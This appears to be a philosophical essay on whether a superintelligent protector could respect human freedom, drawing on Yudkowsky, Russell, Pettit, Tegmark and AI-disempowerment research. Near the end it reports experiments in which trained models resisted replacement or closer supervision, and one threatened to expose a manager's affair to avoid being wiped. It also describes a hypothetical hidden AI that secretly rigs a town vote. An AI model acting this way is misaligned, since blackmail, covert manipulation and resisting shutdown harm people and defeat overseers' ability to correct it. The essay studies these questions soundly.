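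In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), Yudkowsky adds that the rules should be the same for everyone and that mistakes should have milder consequences. Touching a hot stove might still cause a painful blister, but nobody would end up in a wheelchair for life because they looked away for two seconds. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he had already given aging as an example of a rule he would like to change. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he imagines a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and disappears when people no longer need it.

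Yudkowsky thinks people need regular laws of nature, but not necessarily the ones we have. This differs from the view that God must leave the existing laws alone so that people can learn what their actions do.

A commenter on *Free to Optimize* objected that good rules might be too complex to understand. Gravity acts on mass, but a rule against injury would depend on concepts like bodies, harm and consent, which are very hard to define in physical terms. Applying it might take an intelligence, and people would then live in a world run by an alien mind. The commenter thought it might be better for that mind to seem like a person, because people are good at predicting other people.

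Yudkowsky replied that judges' thinking is complicated too, but other people can predict their decisions because they think in similar ways. People would need to understand the rules, not how the AI had arrived at them. He thinks modern law fails this test badly, and he would like a constitutional limit on its length so that one person could read all of it in a month.

This is a good reply to part of the objection. "Nobody gets cancer" is easy to understand, however hard it was to bring about. But something has to decide how a rule about consent applies to each new case, and people can predict those decisions only in cases where they would decide in much the same way.

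### What would the rules do about murder?

Another commenter asked whether the AI would let him harm others. Yudkowsky's proposal leaves this open, which makes it hard to say whether the AI would stop the man driving over to kill his neighbor.

If blades could not cut human skin, the neighbor would be safe from a knife, but surgeons could not operate. Blades that failed only when the holder meant harm would let surgeons work, but something would have to read the mind of everyone with a knife. That would be much like the God Machine, and people could fairly call it a meddling god.

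A superintelligence would not need to read minds if it followed a rule about results. Suppose it made every wound close within a minute, whatever the cause. Children could learn this rule as easily as they learn that fire burns. A man could still stab his neighbor, who would feel the knife but survive. People who knew this could no longer intend to kill with a knife, but they could still choose whether to hurt each other.

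Even if wounds always healed, a torturer could keep injuring his victim. To prevent this, people would also need a way to escape, such as the power to leave any place where they didn't want to be. That would free the victim, but it would also let prisoners leave and toddlers wander off, and every exception would need another rule. A few simple rules could get rid of most diseases and accidents, but protecting people from each other would take many more, or a mind that judged individual cases.

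When people endanger only themselves, Yudkowsky would make dangerous options hard to reach instead of impossible. In *31 Laws of Fun*, he says that stopping people who have grown capable enough to hurt themselves without outside help may be too much interference. But he also thinks it is unkind to offer people very addictive pleasures that they must resist at every moment of their lives. He is stricter than Mill about temptation, but shares Mill's dislike of paternalism. He says his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf.

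### Does a better world answer theodicy?

*Free to Optimize* is part of *Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky's series of essays on what would make life worth living in a much better future. He calls the series part of a "fully general answer to religious theodicy." Theodicists argue that a world worth having needs things like freedom, effort and responsibility, and that these make suffering unavoidable. Yudkowsky replies that our world is badly designed even for those purposes. If we can describe a world with as much freedom and far less suffering, freedom can't explain why God made this one.

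This is a strong reply to Hick, who defended real hardship by comparing our world with a paradise where nobody could get hurt. Yudkowsky would dislike that paradise too. He says that making a video game easier doesn't always make it better, and that a good future would replace drudgery with worthwhile challenges. But nobody in that future would suffer a broken spine, and God apparently could also have made a world with challenges but without such injuries.

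The reply also works against the view that human freedom explains all suffering. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whose freedom could explain why deer burned alive in forest fires millions of years ago. Some Christians answer that demons have free will too, as Plantinga suggested. But fewer forest fires would not have taken away any human's freedom.

But the reply doesn't answer every defense of God. Plantinga claims only that God might have been unable to create free people who did less evil, and describing a better world doesn't show that free people would have behaved well in it. A skeptical theist can still say that God may have a reason we can't think of, and van Inwagen would say that nobody knows whether Yudkowsky's rules could belong to a workable set of natural laws. This doubt matters less if God is all-powerful and could add a few rules by miracle,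 such as one that makes wounds always close.

If Yudkowsky's superintelligence leaves people free to torture each other, he also has to explain why a benevolent being would allow it, as theologians do for God. He could answer that better rules would prevent the worst of it, but he would then have to specify those rules.

### What people would want if they knew more

Someone would have to choose the rules, and Yudkowsky does not trust the programmers to do it. He points out that slavery once seemed normal and some of our own customs may look just as bad to later generations. In 2004 he proposed that the AI instead work out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. He describes this as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster," were closer to the people we want to be, and had spent longer growing up together.

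His simplest example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is actually in box B. There is an obvious sense in which Fred wants box B, since he would ask for it if he knew. Yudkowsky wants an AI to extend this idea to every human being in three steps:

1. Model each person's mind in enough detail to predict what they would want with more knowledge, more time to think and more contact with others who were also learning.
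2. Find the wishes on which these predicted people strongly agree, giving more weight to firm and settled wishes than to weak or confused ones.
3. Act on those wishes, and leave the matter open where the predictions are uncertain or disagree.

A strong and clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might therefore count for more than a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. He also thought it should be more cautious the further its predictions went beyond what people now think. A *short-distance* prediction is one that people would readily accept if someone explained it, such as the fact about box B. A *medium-distance* prediction is one they would accept only after long education and argument. At a *long distance*, they would find their own predicted wishes incomprehensible.

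Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. Reading his mind would show that he hates Steve, believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to outgrow his own. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated volition does not include killing Steve, though he considers this a medium-distance prediction.

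Steve wants to live, and that is reason enough for the AI to stop Fred from killing him, even if Fred would still want to after a thousand years of reflection. The AI doesn't need to consult a better Fred. So the obvious objection, that the AI would be overruling what Fred wants now in the name of someone who doesn't exist, hardly matters in this case.

If an AI may act on what a woman would want after growing wiser for fifty years, it can justify almost anything it does to her, and she can't check whether its prediction is right. This objection is more serious when no one else is in danger. Yudkowsky sees the same danger when people act on such predictions about each other. He says a person helping a friend, Fred, should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it." He allows an AI to go further because he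 thinks it could predict better, and because granting a wish that the AI knew would kill Fred would not help him.

His reason justifies a warning, or perhaps a delay, better than it justifies silently overruling someone. OpenAI has a safer rule here, that a model must not treat its prediction of a user's decision as the decision itself. Yudkowsky suggests nearly the opposite, that the AI should perhaps not argue with people who object, because they ought to work out their own philosophy. That would protect them from pressure but leave them without an explanation.

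A reader called Christian Rovner raised another problem. If 80 percent of people turned out to be selfish even after the AI's improvements, they might take all power away from the other 20 percent. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real possibility. He still refused to program in a bill of rights, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. As a possible safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted result and could stop the AI from starting, but could not change its plans.

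The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments on *What I Think, If Not Why* that many people would regard building such an AI as an act of war, even if the AI made its choices in a kind way. Yudkowsky replied that someone who volunteers to divide a pie fairly is not like someone who takes all of it. This is true, but the others might still want to know who gave the volunteer the right to divide it.

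Nobody has tested coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky said his essay described what he wanted rather than how to build it, and that parts of it became obsolete within two days.

### Machines that ask, and machines that decline

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives people's present choices a larger role. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. This uncertainty gives a machine a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off.

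Russell gives the example of a robot, Robbie, who is deciding whether to book a hotel for his owner, Harriet. As far as Robbie knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. If he books it at once, its average value is +10. If he asks first, there is a 40 percent chance that she dislikes the idea and stops him, which gives 0, and a 60 percent chance that she likes it, which gives +30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = +18 on average, more than the +10 from booking at once.

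The calculation assumes that Harriet always knows what is good for her. Suppose instead that she sometimes gives the wrong answer, and that her chance of doing so is the same however good or bad the hotel is. When she is wrong, she rejects a booking she would have liked or accepts one she would have hated, so a wrong answer is worth 0.4 × −20 = −8 on average. If she is wrong 20 percent of the time, asking is worth 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × −8 = +12.8, so Robbie should still ask. If she is wrong more than about 31 percent of the time, he does better by acting without asking her. A machine that already knew exactly what she wanted would have no reason to ask.

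Robbie's deference has the same weakness as Mill's first reason for leaving people alone, because it depends on how much the helper knows. A superintelligence that understood Harriet better than she did would ask her only if she cared about making the decision herself. Russell can reply that people do care about deciding for themselves, so a machine that satisfied their preferences would have to take that into account.

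For the same reason, such a machine might sometimes decline to help. Russell compares this to parents who eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces so that the child will learn, though he says the comparison is imperfect because children can't switch their parents off. He worries that people who can leave everything to machines will stop learning how to run their own civilization. By his estimate, earlier generations spent about a trillion person-years learning what they knew and passing it on, and this could stop once nobody needed to do it. He thinks the remedy is mostly cultural, because people would have to want to stay capable.

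It is easy to defend letting a child tie his own shoelaces when there is no hurry, but a good parent would still carry him out of a burning house. Russell also doesn't think machines should help one person hurt another. He cites the economist John Harsanyi, who held that goodwill toward one person can never oblige anyone to help him harm someone else. Robbie would therefore refuse to drive a man to his neighbor's house to commit murder, however much the man wanted it.

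The hotel calculation concerns an imaginary robot, but researchers have started to build assistants on similar principles. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, tested one in the video game *Minecraft*. The assistant had to work out what a player was building while helping to build it, and players needed fewer actions to finish. This is evidence that a machine can help without knowing the goal in advance. But the researchers counted saving people effort as success, so they did not test whether a machine can tell when people would be better off making the effort themselves.

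### When nothing needs doing

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would live for if machines could do everything better. Swapping work for leisure would not be enough, because technology could also remove the practical point of many leisure activities. People would not need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge straight into their brains. Even parents might wonder whether a robot would raise their children better.

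Bostrom thinks such lives could still be very good. People could enjoy themselves, have rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. Some purposes would remain even without games, because people could want things that only a particular person could provide, as when a woman wants a song that her brother wrote himself.

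Yudkowsky is less hopeful about people living beside much greater minds. He thinks most people dislike being overshadowed, so the superintelligence should stay well away from whatever they are trying to achieve. He also says that a challenge feels less real when there is a way around it, even to somebody who refuses to use the shortcut. On this view, Bostrom's golfers would always know that their challenge was artificial.

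Chess is some evidence for Bostrom's view. Computers have been able to beat the world champion since 1997, but people have not lost interest, and Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. Most people play chess for fun, though, and a surgeon whose patients no longer need her may feel her loss more deeply. Her loss would be real, but it would not justify keeping people ill so that she could operate on them.

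### An AI that thinks it is in a simulation

Josef Habdank, an engineer, wants an AI to respect people's choices even when nobody can supervise it. In *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026), he proposes teaching it a worldview called *Simulation Theology*. According to this worldview, our universe is a simulation whose maker uses human lives to train a mind, as engineers train robots in simulated worlds. The maker needs people to choose freely and live in different ways. If an AI controlled them, their lives would be useless as training data, and the maker might end the simulation, and the AI with it.

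Habdank does not claim that any of this is true. He says the AI should know that people constructed the worldview and that nobody can currently confirm or refute its central premise. A harmful plan is irrational for the AI when *pqL* is greater than *G*, where *p* is the probability the AI gives the worldview, *q* is the chance that the plan provokes the maker, *L* is what the AI would then lose, and *G* is what it would otherwise gain. With invented numbers, if *p* is 10 percent, *q* is 1 percent and *L* is 1,000,000, the AI should reject any plan that gains it less than 1,000. If *p* falls to 0.1 percent, the limit falls to 10. Habdank adds that the AI could not calculate *q*, since it can't know how much harm the maker will tolerate. He would also prefer an AI that cared about people to one that merely feared the maker.

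An AI with this worldview would accept an informed adult's refusal of help, even lifesaving help. If someone was unconscious or too young to decide, it would help, because death is irreversible and a person who survives can still refuse help later. It would never help one person coerce or harm another, and it could protect the intended victim because it would not have to respect a choice to hurt someone else.

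The AI would therefore refuse to help the man who was driving over to kill his neighbor, and it could warn the neighbor or jam the gun. But Habdank says only that the AI may protect people, not that it must. If Singer is right, it would be wrong for the AI not to save the neighbor when it easily could. Habdank also says the AI should not refuse to help people because of speculative harms in the distant future, so it could sell the man a car if it knew nothing of his plan.

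The worldview's theodicy is much like Hick's, since the maker allows hardship partly to train resilience. An AI might conclude that it should allow hardship too, or even cause some. Habdank forbids this because the AI can see that suffering is harmful but can't know whether it has any training value. Skeptical theists similarly say that people should save a drowning child even if God may have a reason not to. The rule is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a story in which the most powerful being lets children drown.

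It would also be strange for an AI to respect people only to keep the maker's data clean. Habdank answers that we should judge the AI's behavior by ordinary ethics, and that the worldview is only a means of getting it to behave well. He reports no experiments, so we don't know whether the worldview would do that. He proposes comparing nine versions of the same model, including one trained on an irrelevant cosmology and one that learns the same commitments as plain rules, without the simulation. If the plain rules work as well, he says, developers should use those instead.

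## Are people free if their protector can always overrule them?

Suppose a superintelligence did learn to respect people's choices and went centuries without stopping anyone from doing anything. It could still stop people whenever it liked, and the philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this alone would make them unfree.

### The kind master

Pettit thinks a slave with a kind master is not free at all, because he does everything by his master's permission. In Pettit's example, the master has a legal right to whip the slave for no reason, but he never does, and he lets the slave come and go. If freedom just means that nobody interferes with you, this slave is largely free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some people find this conclusion "deeply counterintuitive". In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit traced his idea to ancient Rome, where having a master, or *dominus*, made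 a person unfree.

Pettit therefore defines freedom as the absence of *domination*. One agent dominates another if it can interfere with the other's choices at will, even if it never does. Dahl and Nexø also give the examples of a wife under her husband's power and the subject of an almighty king. Americans in the eighteenth century objected to British taxes on the same grounds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "the subjects of a kindly master were subjects still", and a parliament that could take one penny from them could also take their last.

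Pettit also imagines a master who sometimes interferes, but less often when the slave tells him jokes and compliments him. If freedom is the absence of interference, the slave can make himself freer by groveling, which seems absurd. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the older view, reply that this slave is still less free than other people, because he can't both go where he likes and say what he likes. That is a good answer for most masters, but it doesn't help with one who would never interfere whatever the slave said or did, such as a perfectly restrained superintelligence.

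### A superintelligence that almost never acts

Suppose a superintelligence could overrule any of the million decisions a woman makes in her life, but overrules only one, when she is about to drive drunk past a school. On the non-interference view she is free in the other 999,999, while Pettit would say she is free in none of them, since each one stands only because the superintelligence allows it.

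Pettit's verdict seems too harsh if it means that a person with such a protector is as badly off as a slave. Even a slave with a kind master has to worry that the master will change his mind, or die and leave the slave to a crueler son. A protector whose character could never change would give her no such reason to worry, although she would have trouble finding out that its character was fixed. She would still have a lower standing than someone who answers to nobody, and many people would mind that, but it would not ruin her life as a whipping would.

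Pettit's view also gives an advanced being little reason to hold back. The being dominates people because of what it *can* do, so it dominates them just as much when it does nothing. If it watches a man drive off to kill his neighbor, the neighbor dies subject to both the killer's power and the being's. God would dominate people in this sense even under a rule of never intervening. Domination is a good reason not to create such a being, or for the being to give up some of its power permanently, but it is a poor reason for a being that keeps its power to let the neighbor die.

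### Three protectors

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In three of them, a superintelligence has more power than all of humanity and uses it with some restraint.

In the book, everybody knows that the *benevolent dictator* runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people are glad that it does. It has abolished poverty and disease and divided the world into sectors for different ways of life, such as learning, religion or pleasure. Everyone has to wear a bracelet that watches them and can sedate or kill them.

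The *gatekeeper* interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. People have helper robots that are slightly less intelligent than they are, but technology can never advance past a certain point. The gatekeeper would let the man kill his neighbor and let patients die of any disease that only a superintelligence could cure.

The *protector god* knows and can do almost everything. It tries to make people as happy as possible, but intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of being in control. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists.

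If freedom is the absence of interference, people are freest under the gatekeeper, which forbids them only one thing. Pettit would say that all three beings dominate them. Even on his view, the gatekeeper has one advantage, because its makers could choose its single rule in advance, as Odysseus chose to be tied to the mast. But only the generation that chose the rule would have this advantage, since everyone born later would be bound by a rule they couldn't repeal.

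### Does hiding the protector help?

Suppose a town votes on building a dam that the protector god knows would burst. Left alone, the town would approve it by 20 votes. The protector delays two buses, so 30 supporters miss the vote and the dam loses by 10. The townspeople think they decided the matter themselves. But if the dam had been more popular, the protector would have delayed more buses, so the town could not have approved it.

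The concealment protects the townspeople's belief that they are free but reduces their freedom, since people can't object to a decision or ask for the reasons behind it if they don't know anyone made it. If the protector had published a report on the dam, the voters would probably have rejected it, and the choice would have been theirs. This is one reason Yudkowsky wanted people to really steer their own lives.

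Hiding the protector has some benefits for people's character. If people knew about it, they might stop trying to solve their own problems or start to flatter it, and Hick thought that God had to stay hidden for a similar reason. But other people would suffer for these benefits. Tegmark points out that the protector would have to allow some suffering it could prevent, because too many lucky escapes would give it away. He compares it to the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who could not act on every decoded message without revealing that they had broken the German codes. A sailor might accept that reason for not getting a warning, because the Germans would have changed their codes if they had found out. It would be much harder to justify letting him drown so that other people could go on feeling in control.

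Secrecy matters less when nobody's choice is at stake. If the protector quietly stopped a virus from mutating, it would not be overriding anybody's choice, and it could tell people later.

### Everyone is already under some power

Someone could object that nobody is free in Pettit's sense, since winter and gravity restrict people far more than a kind master does. Pettit replies that only agents can dominate, because a storm has no will for anyone to fear or please. This explains why Allison would resent a neighbor who locked her in more than she resents the snow against her door. But the distinction would be little comfort to a man dying of malaria, who might gladly accept some domination in exchange for a cure.

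States are a more serious problem, because they are agents and can put anyone in prison. Pettit thinks a state does not dominate its citizens if they share control over it through elections, courts and the right to challenge its decisions. The philosopher Thomas Simpson objects in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that if the people are strong enough to control the state, they are strong enough to oppress any one person whenever they choose. If he is right, nobody has ever been completely free from domination, and it makes more sense to ask how dominated people are. By that measure a superintelligence would still be much worse than a democratic government, since all of humanity together could not resist it.

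Refusing a protector also leaves some people under the power of others. The woman locked in the cellar already has a cruel master, and she would be much better off under a kind one that let her out and then left her alone. Pettit can agree with part of this, since he wants the law to protect wives from their husbands and workers from their employers. But the protector would need only enough power to free people like her, and her case does not justify letting it decide how a town votes.

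### Could any condition bind a stronger being?

People accept powerful governments partly because those governments' power comes with conditions. The same conditions might not work on a superintelligence.

**Consent** would have to come before the being gained power, while people could still refuse. Even then, if 90 percent of humanity voted for a protector, the other 10 percent could not opt out. Mill would not enforce a contract to sell oneself into slavery, and a vote for a protector that nobody can remove looks a lot like that contract. Consent given after the being took charge would prove very little, because the being could probably talk almost anyone into agreeing.

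**A right to leave** exists in Tegmark's dictatorship, where people can move between sectors whenever they like. Someone who grew up in a strict religious sector and hates it can move to another, but she will still live under the dictator, because it rules every sector. A place outside its reach would let her escape its rule, but a violent father could also take his children there.

**Revocable authority** would mean that people could switch the being off or take back its powers. An ordinary machine can't guard its off switch, but a superintelligence could, so the switch would work only as long as the being allowed it to. Russell's idea of keeping a machine uncertain about what people want is meant to make it accept being switched off. In practice, the responsibility falls on the makers, who can refuse to build a machine that would resist.

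If **several powers checked one another**, people's freedom would not depend on any one being's goodwill, because others of similar strength could restrain it. But the powers might protect one another's interests rather than ours. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a balance of power among themselves by dividing up Poland.

A kind superintelligence could still choose to accept all of these conditions, obeying votes and publishing everything it did. Pettit would say it still dominated people, since it could change its mind. But they would have much more control over their lives than under the protector god, and they would at least find out if the superintelligence changed its mind.

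### Why governments listen to people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments may pay attention to their citizens more because they need them than because of elections. Citizens pay taxes, do the work and serve in the army, and even a dictator needs policemen, who might refuse an order. If AI systems did all of this, a government could ignore everyone. States funded by oil already depend less on their citizens and often listen to them less.

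People could lose control in this way without any AI seizing power. Companies that kept humans in charge of their decisions would lose business to companies that didn't, and countries would face the same pressure from their rivals. People might stay rich for a long time while their influence shrank. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them until they could no longer afford land or energy.

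Kulveit and colleagues also give three reasons to doubt that the economy, culture and the state would keep each other in check:

1. Power in one area can do harm in another as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to influence both laws and public opinion.
2. Using one system to fix another can just move the problem. If the state supports everyone whose job has disappeared, people depend on the state, which no longer depends on them.
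3. The same incentives to replace people operate in all of these systems at once.

Oil states are good evidence for part of this argument, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. So citizens may keep their power after a government stops needing their money, at least if they have strong institutions beforehand. But Norway still needed Norwegians to run everything else. *Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace people almost everywhere, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted progress as an assumption such scenarios share.

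Pettit's account doesn't fit this future well, because there may be no master. Nobody would have decided to rule, and each AI system might be doing exactly what its owner asked, but people would still be unable to change how they were governed. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have, taxing AI profits, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since countries that adopted them might fall behind. They also say nobody has a plausible concrete plan for preventing the problem.

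### Who would hold the switch?

Nobody can yet assume that a superintelligence would be kind or restrained. For example, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) compare our position to learning that superintelligent aliens are on their way to Earth in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They argue that the arrival would be very dangerous even if every theory about what the aliens wanted was wrong and the aliens might well come in peace.

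The usual remedy is *alignment*, which means getting an AI to want what some group of people wants. An AI with its own goals might take power from everyone, because power is useful for almost any goal. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment creates another danger, because an AI that faithfully served a few people would let them take power instead. They doubt that anyone can be trusted with so much power.

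Making a superintelligence's authority revocable does not necessarily make people free. If a government can switch the AI off or change its instructions at any time, the AI no longer dominates the government, but the government now dominates everybody else, without needing soldiers who might refuse to shoot. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish an AI that shares a group's *current* goals from one that keeps following the group's goals as they change. The second kind is easier to correct, but for the same reason easier to misuse.

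They think the dilemma can be escaped. If the group includes everyone whose interests matter, the AI has nobody outside it to oppress. An AI with a limited goal might also have less use for unlimited power. But they argue that many current training methods make misuse easier, because a method that gets an AI to do what its makers want works just as well for makers with terrible aims.

### A virtuous AI or an obedient one?

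Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested a similar tradeoff in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*. They wrote a constitution for a *virtuous* AI, based on Aristotle's ethics, which values honesty and justice but also independence and self-respect. They wrote another for a *subordinate* AI, based on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave", who accepts goals that others set for him. An AI model then criticized and rewrote answers to fit each constitution, and the researchers trained models on the rewritten answers.

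The researchers began with Mistral-7B, a small model that already had ordinary safety training. They asked it about 779 statements on matters such as gaining power, avoiding human monitoring and becoming more intelligent. It gave the answer they considered risky 32.3 percent of the time. This rose to 52.9 percent after extra training on the virtuous constitution and fell to 14.6 percent after training on the subordinate one. But when asked for help with things like cybercrime and misinformation, the subordinate version gave harmful answers 21.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.2 percent for the virtuous version.

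They also tested how two larger models behaved as office assistants. In 240 scenarios, each run ten times, the model read emails saying that the company was about to replace it, supervise it more closely or limit it in some other way. In ten other scenarios, managers had overruled their own expert's warning and told the model to approve something harmful, such as selling contaminated food. The table compares both versions with a control that had learned only to be helpful.

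| | Helpful only | Virtuous | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-35B** | | | |
| Gave risky answers about power and independence | 49.8% | 49.7% | 29.1% |
| Acted against a decision about itself | 54.3% | 51.2% | 29.3% |
| Approved the harmful act | 17.5% | 8.5% | 63.0% |
| **Mistral-Large** | | | |
| Gave risky answers about power and independence | 60.3% | 51.1% | 35.6% |
| Acted against a decision about itself | 51.6% | 42.5% | 20.2% |
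| Approved the harmful act | 78.2% | 63.3% | 82.9% |

The subordinate models gave in more easily, both to limits on themselves and to orders to harm other people. This is good evidence of a tradeoff between the two constitutions. It is weaker evidence for the paper's title. On these measures, the virtuous versions of the larger models resisted people no more than the helpful-only control did, and on Mistral-Large they resisted less. (In a separate test, in which a user pressed the Qwen model over several messages to give something up, the virtuous version did hold out more than the control.)

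The measures also cover a lot of harmless behavior. Wanting to be more creative counted as a risky answer, and merely asking the company to reconsider counted as acting against its decision. But some of the resistance was harmful. In one run, the virtuous Qwen model learned that a manager was going to wipe it that afternoon, and threatened to expose his affair unless he canceled. Its instructions had told it to put business results above ethics, but the threat was still hardly virtuous in Aristotle's sense.

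Del Pinal and colleagues say they measured a tendency toward independence and control, not a wish to hurt anyone. They suggest that virtuous superintelligences might let people flourish, perhaps within areas "suitable" for human abilities, but that this would not be entirely up to us. Such superintelligences would be kind masters in Pettit's sense.

An AI might avoid both problems if it refused to do harm but never resisted being switched off. Similarly, a soldier can refuse to shoot prisoners and still hand over his rifle when his commander dismisses him. Neither the virtuous constitution nor the subordinate one required both behaviors, so the experiments don't show that the combination is impossible.
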